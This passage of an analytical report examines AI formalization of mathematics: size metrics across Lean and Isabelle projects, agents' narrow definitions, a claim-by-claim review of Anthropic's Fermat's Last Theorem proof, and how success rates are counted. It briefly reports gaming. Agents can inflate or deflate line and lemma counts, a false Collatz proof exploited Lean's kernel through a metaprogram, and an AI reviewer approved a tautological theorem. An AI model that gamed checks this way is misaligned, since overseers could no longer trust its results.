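Even two Isabelle proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in length depending on how much they use the existing library. The Urysohn metrization theorem gives conditions under which a topological space has a notion of distance. Its proof takes 2,174 lines in Megalodon and 1,196 in Bryant and colleagues' Isabelle version. Mulligan and Paulson, who also used an AI agent and Isabelle, needed 275. They relied on the topology already in Isabelle's library, whereas Bryant and colleagues' agents defined everything from scratch. The factor therefore compares two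 projects fairly only if both build on the same library. It also falls as a library grows, so the same proof may look smaller if it is formalized next year.

The result also depends on which lines are counted. The proof of the Tietze theorem takes 324 lines in Isabelle and 10,369 in Megalodon, 32 times as many. But the Isabelle agents had moved most of the argument into helper lemmas. The whole Isabelle section, including those lemmas, has 3,597 lines, which reduces the ratio to about three. This comparison still leaves out the lemmas that the Megalodon proof uses.

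### Five textbook projects

In the table, a declaration is a named definition, lemma or theorem. The M2F project covers 312 pages of real analysis, 140 of convex analysis and 27 of a research paper (Wang, Ma and colleagues, *M2F*, 2026).

| Project | Source | Lines | Declarations | Time | Cost | Lines per page | Lines per declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's combinatorics textbook (Lean) | About 500 pages | 130,000 | 5,900 | One week, with 30,000 agents | About $100,000 | 260 | 22 |
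| M2F (Lean) | 479 pages | 153,853 | 4,116 | About three weeks | Counted in calls to Lean, not dollars | 321 | 37 |
| ATLAS (Lean) | 26 books, about 4,100 pages | 483,918 | Over 45,000 | About a week per book | 183 billion tokens, weighted by price | 118 | 11 |
| Topology in Megalodon | 241 pages | 160,000 | Over 1,500, theorems only | Six weeks, with 130,000 lines in the last two | About $100 for the last two weeks | 664 | Up to 107 |
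| Topology in Isabelle | The same 241 pages | 85,472 | 1,005 | 24 active days | About $160 for the second of two phases | 355 | 85 |

ATLAS has the fewest lines per page, partly because its count leaves out comments and blank lines and because its agents formalized only 71.3% of their target statements. Its figure is also an average over books that vary widely. A functional analysis course took 11 lines per page and an algebraic geometry course took 435, with the same system, the same library and mostly the same model. Mathlib probably contained much of the functional analysis, so the agents could cite it. For algebraic geometry they had to build far more themselves, and they still completed only 60% of the statements. Lines per page therefore depend at least as much on the subject and the library as on the system.

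Lines of code per page can also differ between two projects on the same subject. Rammal and colleagues put M2F's analysis textbook at about 40,000 lines, or roughly 130 per page. Their own project, ATLAS, took 24 lines per page for a real analysis course. Both projects used Lean and Mathlib, which covers real analysis extensively. One text may state more results per page, or M2F may have proved again what ATLAS cited from Mathlib.

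Lines per declaration seem to measure style, and Mathlib provides a benchmark. Rammal and colleagues cite figures of 2.1 million lines and 308,129 declarations, or about seven lines each. The AI projects in Lean range from 11 to 37, so their lemmas tend to be longer than those of human experts. But the benchmark depends on which count of declarations is used. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* report about 418,000 theorems and definitions in Mathlib a few months later, which would lower the average to five. An agent can also lower its figure without improving anything, by splitting one proof into many lemmas that nobody else will use.

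Splitting proofs into small pieces also inflates theorem counts. ATLAS has more than 45,000 declarations but only 2,855 completed statements from the textbooks, or about 16 declarations for each. In Meta's project the ratio is 17. Of the 806 results in the Isabelle topology, 195 correspond to numbered results in Munkres and the other 611 are helpers. A few of the 195 prove less than their labels suggest. For example, the one labelled Lemma 23.1 only spells out the definition of a connected space, while Munkres's lemma gives a different way to recognize one.

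The costs are even harder to compare. Urban and Bryant's team paid for monthly subscriptions, which cover far more use than the same money would buy at per-token prices. Bryant and colleagues estimate that the phase that cost them about $160 would have cost $8,895 at list prices. Meta's $100,000 is also an estimate of what its tokens would cost, so $8,895 is the better comparison. Roughly half of the input tokens in Meta's project went to agents that technical problems and restarts kept from finishing. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that the same model could do the work for a third to a tenth of the price.

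### Closing gaps and choosing definitions

None of these figures shows whether other people could build on the code. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) tested this with Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in geometry. The theorem is that a space's cohomology groups, which measure how far local information on the space fails to fit together globally, are all zero above the space's dimension. They wrote the formal statement themselves, using only definitions from Mathlib, and told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to follow a textbook proof. After nine working days they had about 5,000 lines without a `sorry`.

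One of the two, an expert on Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code by the library's standards. Passing Lean's check is only the minimum. A definition should be general enough for uses its author didn't have in mind, and it shouldn't duplicate something already in the library. It should come with a small set of lemmas so users can work with the new object without going back to its definition. Theorems should hold as generally as the argument allows, names should help people find results, and proofs should compile within Lean's normal limits.

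The agent wrote 62 definitions of its own, and the reviewer considered only one of them well done. Mathlib already had that construction for open sets, and the agent extended it to closed sets, so it probably had a model to copy. Another definition gave a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of X. The new name is unnecessary, and it does harm because Lean's simplification tactic depends on the form of an expression and may fail to match a familiar inequality under a different name. A third covered only the kind of object that this proof needed, although the idea applies much more widely. Anyone who needs the general version will have to write it and then connect it to the special one.

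Agents worked through the reviewer's list for two weeks, and then the same expert reviewed the code again. The agents had made every specific change to a theorem that the review asked for, even when that meant rewriting large parts of the project. When the review asked them to find similar improvements themselves, they found almost none that mattered, and their definitions were no better than before. The review had also asked for a set of basic lemmas about cohomology. The agents created a file for these, which made later proofs much cleaner. But they added a new lemma whenever a proof needed one, where a human designer would have looked for a few central properties, and the file grew to almost 800 lines.

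The researchers also ran a loop that rewarded agents for cutting lines of code. It removed redundancy, but Ilin and Nugent call short code only a proxy for good code. A line count can't show whether a definition will suit the next project.

That review covered one theorem, and the reviewer was involved in the project, but human reviewers of the Isabelle topology found the same weakness. A topology on a set specifies which of its subsets count as open. The agents' definition didn't require the open sets to be subsets of that set, so {1} could be open in a space whose only point is 0. The reviewers found no theorem that was wrong as a result, because the theorems included extra assumptions that made up for the omission. Someone who reused the definition without those assumptions could derive nonsense. Bryant and colleagues conclude that the model reliably writes definitions that are good enough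 for the proof at hand but doesn't design them for later use. All these projects ran on models from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, and newer models may well write better definitions. An easy way to check would be to have an expert review a newer model's work on the same theorem.

### Is a proof that nobody reuses worth having?

Hariharan and colleagues' account of the dimension 8 project distinguishes a complete and correct proof from the readable, maintainable and reusable code they had set out to write. Gauss supplied the proof, but part of the work of producing such code remained. Loeffler judged the shortened code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

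Avigad objected that this proof confirmed a theorem nobody doubted and did little for people's understanding or for a shared library. Poor definitions make the objection stronger, because a later user has to prove that those definitions agree with better ones and then carry over every theorem. Ilin and Nugent point out that this can be harder than starting again, in which case the formalization saves no work.

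One reply is that correctness was the goal and that experts are less certain than they sound. Gloeckle and colleagues quote the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, who warned that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. This reply is weak for sphere packing in dimension 8, whose proof is short and famous, but much stronger for the enormous classification of finite simple groups, where the formalizers found a problem in a published argument.

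Another reply is that code can improve after the theorem is proved. Lean rechecks the proof after every edit, so people and agents who reorganize it will notice if they break it. The dimension 8 proof lost more than a third of its lines within about two months. Ilin and Nugent think a large collection of overly specific lemmas would be useless in a library that people read but could still help agents, which can search through it.

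Reuse matters most for the cost of the next project. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the shared foundations of modern mathematics fill 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. Formalizing them at $100,000 each would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. They call such work an investment in infrastructure, because later projects could cite the results instead of proving them. This works only if the formalized books are compatible. If each one has its own definition of a partition or a topology, every later project will have to pay to connect those definitions.

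A one-off proof is still good evidence that an AI system can close gaps in a long argument, but poor evidence that it can build a library or that this proof will make the next theorem easier. The best test of reuse is how much of the code other projects import a year later.

### Better units of size

No single number captures the size of a formalization, but some are harder to inflate than lines.

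| Unit | Why it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of literature covered | Padding the code doesn't change it | Pages differ in density and in how much Mathlib already covers |
| Distinct published theorems proved that Mathlib lacked | Leaves out helper lemmas and citations | Someone has to decide what counts, and theorems differ in difficulty |
| Tokens | Measures the computation spent | Includes wasted work and depends on the model |
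| Human hours replaced | Measures what most readers want to know | Rests on an estimate of work that nobody did |

Page counts work best when a project follows a known text from beginning to end. They are misleading for a short paper that relies on many other papers, since the formalization must also include whatever Mathlib lacks from those. A count of distinct theorems is a better measure in that case, if a person compiles the list from the literature and checks that the formal versions are as strong as the originals. Otherwise, a lemma that only restates a definition will count as much as one that took a week to prove.

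Token counts depend on whether they include the tokens an agent reads or only those it writes. Meta's agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million, because an agent rereads its whole conversation at every turn. Two reports on the same project could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of about 150. Even with one definition, token counts are a poor guide to output. ATLAS used about 31,000 weighted tokens per line for a statistics course and about 900,000 for a course on Lie groups, which describe continuous symmetries. Output also depends on the model. When Rammal and colleagues gave two models the same small textbook and the same budget, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the statements and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%.

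Human hours are the most useful unit but also the easiest to exaggerate. A lab might estimate how long an expert would need to write the same number of lines, but an expert would have written fewer. Prices per line have the same flaw. Rammal and colleagues estimate that their system is already cheaper per line than human experts. Suppose an expert charges $10 a line and proves a theorem in 100 lines, for $1,000. If an agent costs $4 a line but takes 300 lines, the same theorem costs $1,200. A better method is to have experts formalize a random sample of the lemmas, starting from the literature and without seeing the agents' code, and to record their hours. This still leaves out the time needed to plan the whole project.

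A description of the invented Harrow project could replace "four million lines" with "a 60-page paper and 35 theorems from other papers that Mathlib lacked, with two billion output tokens over all five attempts. Three specialists who formalized a sample of 20 lemmas averaged 11 hours per lemma." At that rate, the 600 lemmas in the plan would take one person about 6,600 hours, or between three and four years of full-time work. A reader could question each of these numbers, but they wouldn't grow if the agents wrote the same proof in twice as many lines.

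## Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, examined claim by claim

Anthropic announced its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September 2026 and published the code, a technical timeline and an account of the failed attempts. Outsiders therefore know much more about this run than about the Riemann proof, and can test most of the company's claims one at a time. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human project to formalize the same theorem since 2024, published his own report the same day.

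### The argument that Claude formalized

The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote around 1637 that he had a proof, but nobody has found it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, closed a gap in it with Richard Taylor's help, and published it in 1995. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, notes that the published proof was 129 pages long and relied on many earlier results. Mathlib lacked most of these results, so formalizing the proof also required formalizing much of the literature behind it.

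It is enough to rule out exponent 4 and the odd primes. A solution with exponent 15, for example, would also give one with exponent 3, because a¹⁵ = (a⁵)³. The proof for larger primes assumes a solution with exponent p and derives a contradiction:

1. The solution defines the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). This is an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points one can add together.
2. Wiles and Taylor's work implies that the Frey curve is modular. This means that the coefficients of some modular form, a function with an unusual amount of symmetry, give the number of solutions of the curve's equation modulo almost every prime.
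3. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then yields a modular form of level 2 that matches the curve modulo p. The level is a whole number that describes which symmetries a modular form has.
4. No suitable modular form of level 2 exists, so there was no solution.

Wiles's argument starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell. Ribet's theorem applies only if the Frey curve meets a certain condition, and Barry Mazur's work is used to prove that it does.

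### Failed attempts and a new platform

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on this proof. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, but Anthropic says about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof come from those attempts. That is roughly 735,000 lines, more than five times the length of Meta's whole textbook project.

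Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, the platform that Peng had built with Chen and others, and ran the agents in a new harness based on Claude Code. Each theorem on Prove2Me has a card with its formal statement, a plain-language description and, once Lean has accepted one, a proof. Agents search the descriptions before they add a new statement. Chen and colleagues use the term "proof-sketch" for a proof that relies on other theorems on the platform, whether or not those have been proved. When an agent proves the last unproved theorem that a proof-sketch relies on, the platform automatically marks the sketched theorem as proved, then does the same for any other theorem whose proof-sketch is now complete.

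Agents can also correct each other there. In the project on Hao Huang's cube theorem, one agent wrote a proof sketch that relied on a lemma a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

In a normal Prove2Me project, a person has to confirm the goal, the definitions it uses and the main milestones, one statement at a time, before agents start. For people who can't read Lean, an agent given only the formal code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, which they then compare with the source. In the Fermat run, people wrote only the one-line goal, while Claude agents wrote the other statements and reviewed each other's work. As a result, an intermediate theorem in the code may not mean what its name suggests, although a bad intermediate statement can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof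 of the goal.

### Eleven days in August

The run began in the early hours of 7 August. By the end of the second day, Claude had proved about 2,100 theorems, including one of the main steps in Wiles's argument, a switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5. In their shared plan on the morning of 11 August, the agents allowed another one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. They proved the central step of Ribet's argument on 14 August and the required case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem on the morning of 17 August.

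The extracts in Anthropic's timeline show agents partly remembering the literature and partly reconstructing it. One agent recalled that a certain class number was 1. It then noticed that a standard formula gave 5/12, which didn't fit, and worked out from a related count that the number must be 2. Another time, one agent handed another a step labelled as weeks of work. The second agent finished it in just over two hours, mostly because a proof it had written earlier contained the difficult part.

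Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. On 15 August they caught a false statement, corrected it and completed the branch that depended on it in under three hours. But on the last day one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued for a case instead of computing it, and a second agent did the computation and found a counterexample. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so such mistakes could waste effort but couldn't make the final proof wrong.

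Claude proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. Eastern time on 17 August. Within a minute the platform had marked everything above it as proved, up to Fermat's Last Theorem.

### From "Proved" to a complete check

When someone asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent answered that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The caution was justified because Prove2Me checks one card at a time. When a proof uses another theorem, the platform imports that theorem's statement with a `sorry` in place of its proof, so Lean confirms only that the theorem being proved follows from the imported ones. About 30,000 such checks amount to a complete proof only if the cards also fit together. For example, no two cards may rely on each other, and no card may use an axiom that the platform has overlooked.

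Anthropic's team closed this gap by recompiling all 29,511 cards outside the platform on 18 August and building them as a single Lean project on 19 August. The agent had expected the single build to take about a week of extra work. The build fails unless the final theorem rests on exactly the three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's, which confirms that Claude's statement is correct. Both versions exclude zero, so they avoid the mistake in Buzzard's faulty example.

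The team later ran two outside tools on the released files. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and rechecked the entire proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, the independent kernel, also accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified nanoda to run faster, but it published the changes and says they don't change the rules for accepting a proof.

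Buzzard repeated the most important of these tests. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that he compiled the code and that comparator accepted it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* adds that he looked for cheating. He had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a convenient tactic. Such lines were worth checking because the false Collatz proof in July had needed a metaprogram to exploit Lean's kernel. Buzzard considers it extremely unlikely that Claude finished the proof with a hack, because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the theorem requires.

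Five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits published a joke proof that relied on a bug. That bug doesn't affect Claude's proof, because the extra axiom would have made Anthropic's build fail.

Outsiders have therefore confirmed the proof up to level 4 of the verification scale. It would reach level 5 if someone outside Anthropic repeated the check with nanoda, though there is little reason to expect a different result.

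### Exponents below 17

Buzzard writes in his report that Claude's version of Mazur's argument rules out the Frey curve only for p ≥ 17, so that this proof works only for those exponents. That sounds as if part of the proof were missing.

The restriction comes from a step that compares two special points, called cusps, on a curve that classifies elliptic curves. The order of the difference between the cusps is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, and the step works only if this order is greater than 1. For p = 17 the fraction is 16/12 = 4/3, so the order is 4. For p = 13 it is 12/12 = 1, so the step fails. It also fails for 3, 5 and 7, so these four exponents need another proof. For p = 11 the fraction is 10/12 = 5/6, so the order is 5 and the step should work. Anthropic's timeline describes the argument as covering 11 as well as 17 and above.

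That proof dates from the nineteenth century, when Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes. A prime p is regular if it doesn't divide the size of the class group of the number system formed by adding the p-th roots of 1 to the rational numbers. The smallest prime that isn't regular is 37, so Kummer's theorem covers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and overlaps with Claude's argument for the primes from 17 to 31. Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025) had already formalized Kummer's theorem in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, and Anthropic's project includes files adapted from theirs. Mathlib contains a much older proof for exponent 4.

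A reader who knew none of this could still rule out a missing exponent, because the final theorem covers every exponent from 3 up and Lean would have reported any omission as an unproved case.

### What people contributed

Anthropic states that people wrote "no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement" of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. The announcement quotes two of Peng's instructions: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The Jacobian is a geometric object that Mazur's and Ribet's arguments both use. Both instructions concern the order of the work and contain no proof ideas. The agents otherwise decided the order themselves, using the platform's graph.

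Peng's background makes it less likely that the instructions contained hidden expertise. He holds a post at Columbia's business school and works on AI tools rather than number theory. His instructions about what to do next are therefore quite different from Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis.

At least one person who knew the mathematics well was also reading along. Early on 12 August, an agent considered a human reviewer's remark that the finished part of the proof based on Mazur's work followed an argument he published in 1977, rather than the 1978 argument usually cited for this step. The agent reread the statements and agreed. Claude had finished that part about five hours earlier, so the remark didn't help to find the proof. But it does show that "no mathematics" refers only to mathematics that went into the proof, since the agents did receive mathematical comments from a person.

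People contributed most before 7 August. When the first attempts failed, they recognized that the agents were losing track of the project, chose Prove2Me as a remedy and set up a new harness. Without their intervention there might have been no proof. "Largely autonomously" fairly describes the eleven days, but not the whole effort to get Claude to prove the theorem.

Only Anthropic can confirm how few times humans intervened. Claude chose most of the extracts in the timeline, and Anthropic has not published a log of every human message. The claim is plausible, and a log would let outsiders check it. With so little human input, the log would be easy to produce.

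Some press coverage described less human involvement than Anthropic did. Under the heading "Human input was two sentences", The Next Web treated Peng's two instructions as the only ones. Anthropic presents them as examples, and its timeline mentions other human comments.

The same article claims that the failed and successful attempts used the same agents and model weights, "with a coordination platform as the only variable". But at least two other things changed. The article's previous paragraph mentions a new harness, and the successful run could reuse code from the failed ones. The model may also have changed, since Anthropic doesn't say that the earlier attempts ran on the same one.

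DAPLab, the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, is more careful and calls the result evidence that the environments agents work in matter as much as the models. The failures suggest that the model needed something like Prove2Me, but they can't show how much of the success to credit to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own case studies. In one, six agents formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 151,000 lines, slightly more than Meta's 30,000 agents wrote for their textbook. But the six agents had both a better harness and newer models than Meta's did. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would have to give one model the same task with and without the platform.

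### What the system started with

Claude had a detailed exposition of Wiles's argument to follow, about 150 pages long, which Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor published in 1995 and which simplifies the argument in places. The agents also drew on the original papers and on whatever the model had learned of them in training. The opening reduction to the Frey curve follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. The agents had no human blueprint for the rest, which is most of the proof, so they had to divide the exposition into small statements themselves.

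Besides Mathlib and the lines from the failed attempts, the project also uses 106 files of code adapted from Buzzard's project and the one on regular primes. These are less than 0.2% of all the files, but their value was greater than their share. For instance, they provided the case of small exponents and part of the machinery Wiles and Taylor used to prove that the curve is modular.

Most of this material was public before the run, so anyone else's system could use it too. We can learn more from what the system lacked. When Gauss finished the sphere packing proof in dimension 8, people had already written a detailed blueprint and most of the definitions. Claude had to choose definitions for a much larger body of mathematics that would all work together in thousands of later theorems.

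### Restricted versions of famous theorems

The milestones in Anthropic's timeline include theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude proved each one only in the special case that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. According to the project's documentation, none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examined the differences more closely. For selected passages, one AI agent compared the code with the published papers and a second agent checked the first one's report. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve by several equivalent geometric properties, one of which is that a standard curve, X₀(N), maps onto it. Claude's definition requires only that a modular form's coefficients match the numbers of solutions to the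 curve's equation modulo primes. Mathematicians know how to derive one description from the other, but Asher found no formal proof of this in the code. Another definition, which Ribet's step uses, applies only to Frey curves.

Asher found no mathematical errors, and these differences can't weaken the final theorem, whose statement involves neither elliptic curves nor modular forms. But they matter to anyone who wants to reuse the code. A number theorist who needs Ribet's theorem for a different curve will find only the Frey case and have to generalize it.

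### Why the counts differ

Several figures for the size of the proof are in circulation, and most of them are correct counts of different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 30,300 theorems | Everything Claude proved on the platform, including statements that the final proof doesn't use |
| 29,511 theorems | The cards on which the final theorem depends |
| About 533,000 lemmas | Helpers inside the proof files |
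| 13 million lines | The version that Anthropic checked in August, without Mathlib |
| 10.5 million lines | The same version without generated boilerplate |
| 13.4 to 13.5 million lines | Counts by Buzzard and by Claude from about two weeks or more after the run |

The last difference probably comes from the project's update from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33, when about a quarter of its proof files changed and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs.

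Much of the length is a side effect of the platform. Ullrich (2026), who developed the current version of Lean with de Moura, counted 60,475 files, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, about a third of Mathlib's median. Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement and proof in separate files, so the 29,511 theorems would account for all but about 1,450 of the files. Because of this separation, an agent that needed a small fact often proved it again in its own file.

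About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with Buzzard's project, and Claude's answer included figures on duplication. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project. Two in five theorem statements in these files repeat another one word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Removing both the copies and the boilerplate would leave about 8 million of the 13 million lines, assuming the two don't overlap. Anyone can check these numbers in the public code, which makes them more useful than most self-assessments by a model.

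Even 8 million lines is a lot for this material. Buzzard speaks of thousands of pages of literature, and if the agents covered 5,000, they wrote about 1,600 distinct lines per page, more than twice the highest figure among the textbook projects. Research papers skip more steps than textbooks do and rely more on mathematics that Mathlib doesn't cover, so Claude didn't necessarily write inefficiently. The number of helper lemmas, 18 per theorem, is less unusual and close to the ratios in Meta's project and in ATLAS.

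The code is also slow to build and hard to maintain. A complete build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 cores, nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib by Buzzard's measurement. About 11,700 files override Lean's limit on how much computation a proof may use, and some remove the limit altogether. In his statement for Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard called the products of autoformalization "robust enough to be built upon", because each layer of the proof uses the one beneath it. That is clearly true within a fixed version of Lean, since 29,511 theorems compile together. But almost one proof file in five needed repair after the update, so anyone who builds on the code must either stay on an old version of Lean or have agents repair it regularly.

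### Tokens and dollars

Anthropic reports six billion output tokens, which is about 203,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems, or about 10,700 per statement if helper lemmas are included. Most of these tokens can't be in the final code. If a line of Lean takes 20 tokens, the 10.5 million lines account for 210 million tokens, less than 4% of the total. The rest presumably went into reasoning, planning, reviews and proofs that Lean rejected.

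Anthropic hasn't published the project's cost. The Next Web multiplied six billion tokens by the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to the one it used, and got $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. The Next Web rightly calls this figure an illustration, since Anthropic used an internal model and pays less than list price for its own computing.

For an outside customer, however, the $300,000 estimate could be far too low, because it leaves out the tokens that the agents read. Meta's agents read about 150 tokens for every one they wrote. At that ratio, Claude's agents would have read almost 900 billion tokens. Even if each token read cost only a hundredth as much as each token written, reading would add about $440,000. The estimate also leaves out salaries, the machines that ran Lean and, most likely, the failed attempts.

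Buzzard's grant of £1 million over five years is a poor comparison for Anthropic's spending because it pays for a different product, though Buzzard himself wonders whether Anthropic spent more. He promised to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Anthropic went further on the first goal by proving everything down to the axioms, but it hasn't attempted the other two.

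Formalizing smaller theorems no longer requires a lab's budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me, and their agents took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

### Verdict on each claim

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem | True for every exponent, but the famous theorems used along the way are restricted versions |
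| A computer checked the proof | True, and Buzzard confirmed it independently, apart from the second kernel |
| It took 11 days | True of the successful run, without the failed attempts, the work on the tools or the two days of rechecks |
| Claude worked largely autonomously | Credible for the 11 days, but people redesigned the setup beforehand, and there is no complete log |
| The proof has 13 million lines | True, but about 5 million of them are probably boilerplate or copies |
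| The run used six billion output tokens | Plausible, but only Anthropic can confirm it, and the total cost is unknown |
| People would have needed years | Probably true, but Buzzard's five-year project isn't a measurement of the same task |

Buzzard writes that we learn essentially nothing mathematical from the work. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, most number theorists were completely sure, and as far as he can tell the formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". The code also can't enter Mathlib as it stands. It has almost no explanations for human readers, and The Next Web reports that Mathlib already has around 3,000 proposed additions waiting and doesn't accept reviews by AI.

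Buzzard thinks we can learn a great deal about autoformalization from this result. Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one left to formalize on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, which had served as a benchmark for 20 years. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects them to start checking new research as it appears and to make refereeing far less painful. He also expects them to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never proved in print. He has long worried about such gaps in the Langlands program, the large body of modern number theory to which Wiles's proof belongs, and formalizing that literature would show whether his worry was justified.

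## From one finished project to a measure of ability

The Fermat run shows that Claude can complete a project of that size, but not how often it would succeed. Calculating a success rate also requires the total number of problems or attempts, including failures. If two labs each announce ten solved problems, but one tried 12 and the other tried 2,000, their success rates are 83% and 0.5%.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the solutions that labs announce "a numerator without a denominator". They draw on a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao, who pointed out that labs announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much they spent.

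### Choosing what to count

A lab that publishes its failures still has to choose which successes to count and what total to divide them by. DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems produced 13 good answers among the 200 that experts could grade, which *LeanMarathon* quotes as 6.5%. Those 13 answers are 1.9% of all 700 problems, and the four that were new are 0.6%. The 6.5% is useful for judging whether to trust an answer from the system. The 0.6% is closer to a rate of solving open problems, although *From Solvers to Research* notes that the list relied on a database's labels and that nobody had separately confirmed that all 700 were open.

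The problems also vary widely in difficulty. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of them, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one was a question from the 2012 test that selected China's Olympiad team. If a list mixes such questions with ones that specialists have tried to solve for decades, the success rate depends mostly on the proportion of each.

### Studies that count their failures

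In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean. DeepMind ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean. It settled nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If the average was $300 across all 353 problems, each success cost almost $12,000. The system also settled 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9%, from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

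News reports counted nine solved Erdős problems, but Formal Conjectures lists parts and variants of a problem separately. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which four were clearly resolved. For a fifth, the answer depends on what "density" means. Of the remaining two, the system settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other. Some statements in the collection were also wrong. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that found short disproofs of several, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. A count of solved statements may therefore include misstated problems if nobody reads the statements.

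*FrontierMath Erdős* fixes more of the conditions in advance. Bloom chose problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them, and the benchmark states them as 68 conjectures in Lean. Contributors to Formal Conjectures had already formalized 50 of these, and Adamczewski and Bloom did the other 18. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance or internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. They could prove or disprove a conjecture, and comparator checked the result. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

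With only two successes in 68, the true rate for problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4% and 10%. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra disproved one of the two conjectures all six times and proved the other all four times, so luck doesn't explain those results. It also resolved three more conjectures, each in only some attempts. One dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. Another 56 conjectures remained unresolved after 172 completed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture, compared with $10,000 in the main test.

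Later work has already surpassed the May study. Moalla and colleagues' much simpler system, using the same model as the full AlphaProof Nexus, did better in a single attempt on five open Erdős problems and cost less. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the simpler system settled eight of 236 other targets listed as open. The 3% result on *FrontierMath Erdős* is probably out of date too, because it predates OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

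Success rates are much higher for formalizing known mathematics. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents formalized 20 research papers on mathematical optimization, and all 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`. Four experts, two per paper, compared the 494 formal items with the papers and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 were spread over seven papers, so only 13 of the 20 papers (65%) had no unfaithful items. In one of the 21, the agents turned a convergence claim into a theorem whose hypothesis and conclusion were the same, and the system's own reviewer approved it.

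The team could correctly describe its result as 100%, 95.7% or 65%. None of these figures applies to mathematics in general, because the papers come from a narrow field and the team had first built a library of the background results the papers rely on.

Denominators are also hard to interpret when a benchmark's designers use AI to choose its problems. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard collects hard theorems, most with published proofs, that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's definitions. Anyone may submit a solution, and comparator checks it. The organizer usually dropped a problem if Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, could solve it with one query, which lowers Aristotle's score relative to other systems. The leaderboard also accepts any correct solution, whatever it cost and however much a person helped, so its scores show what people have done with a system rather than how often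 the system succeeds by itself.

### METR's time horizon

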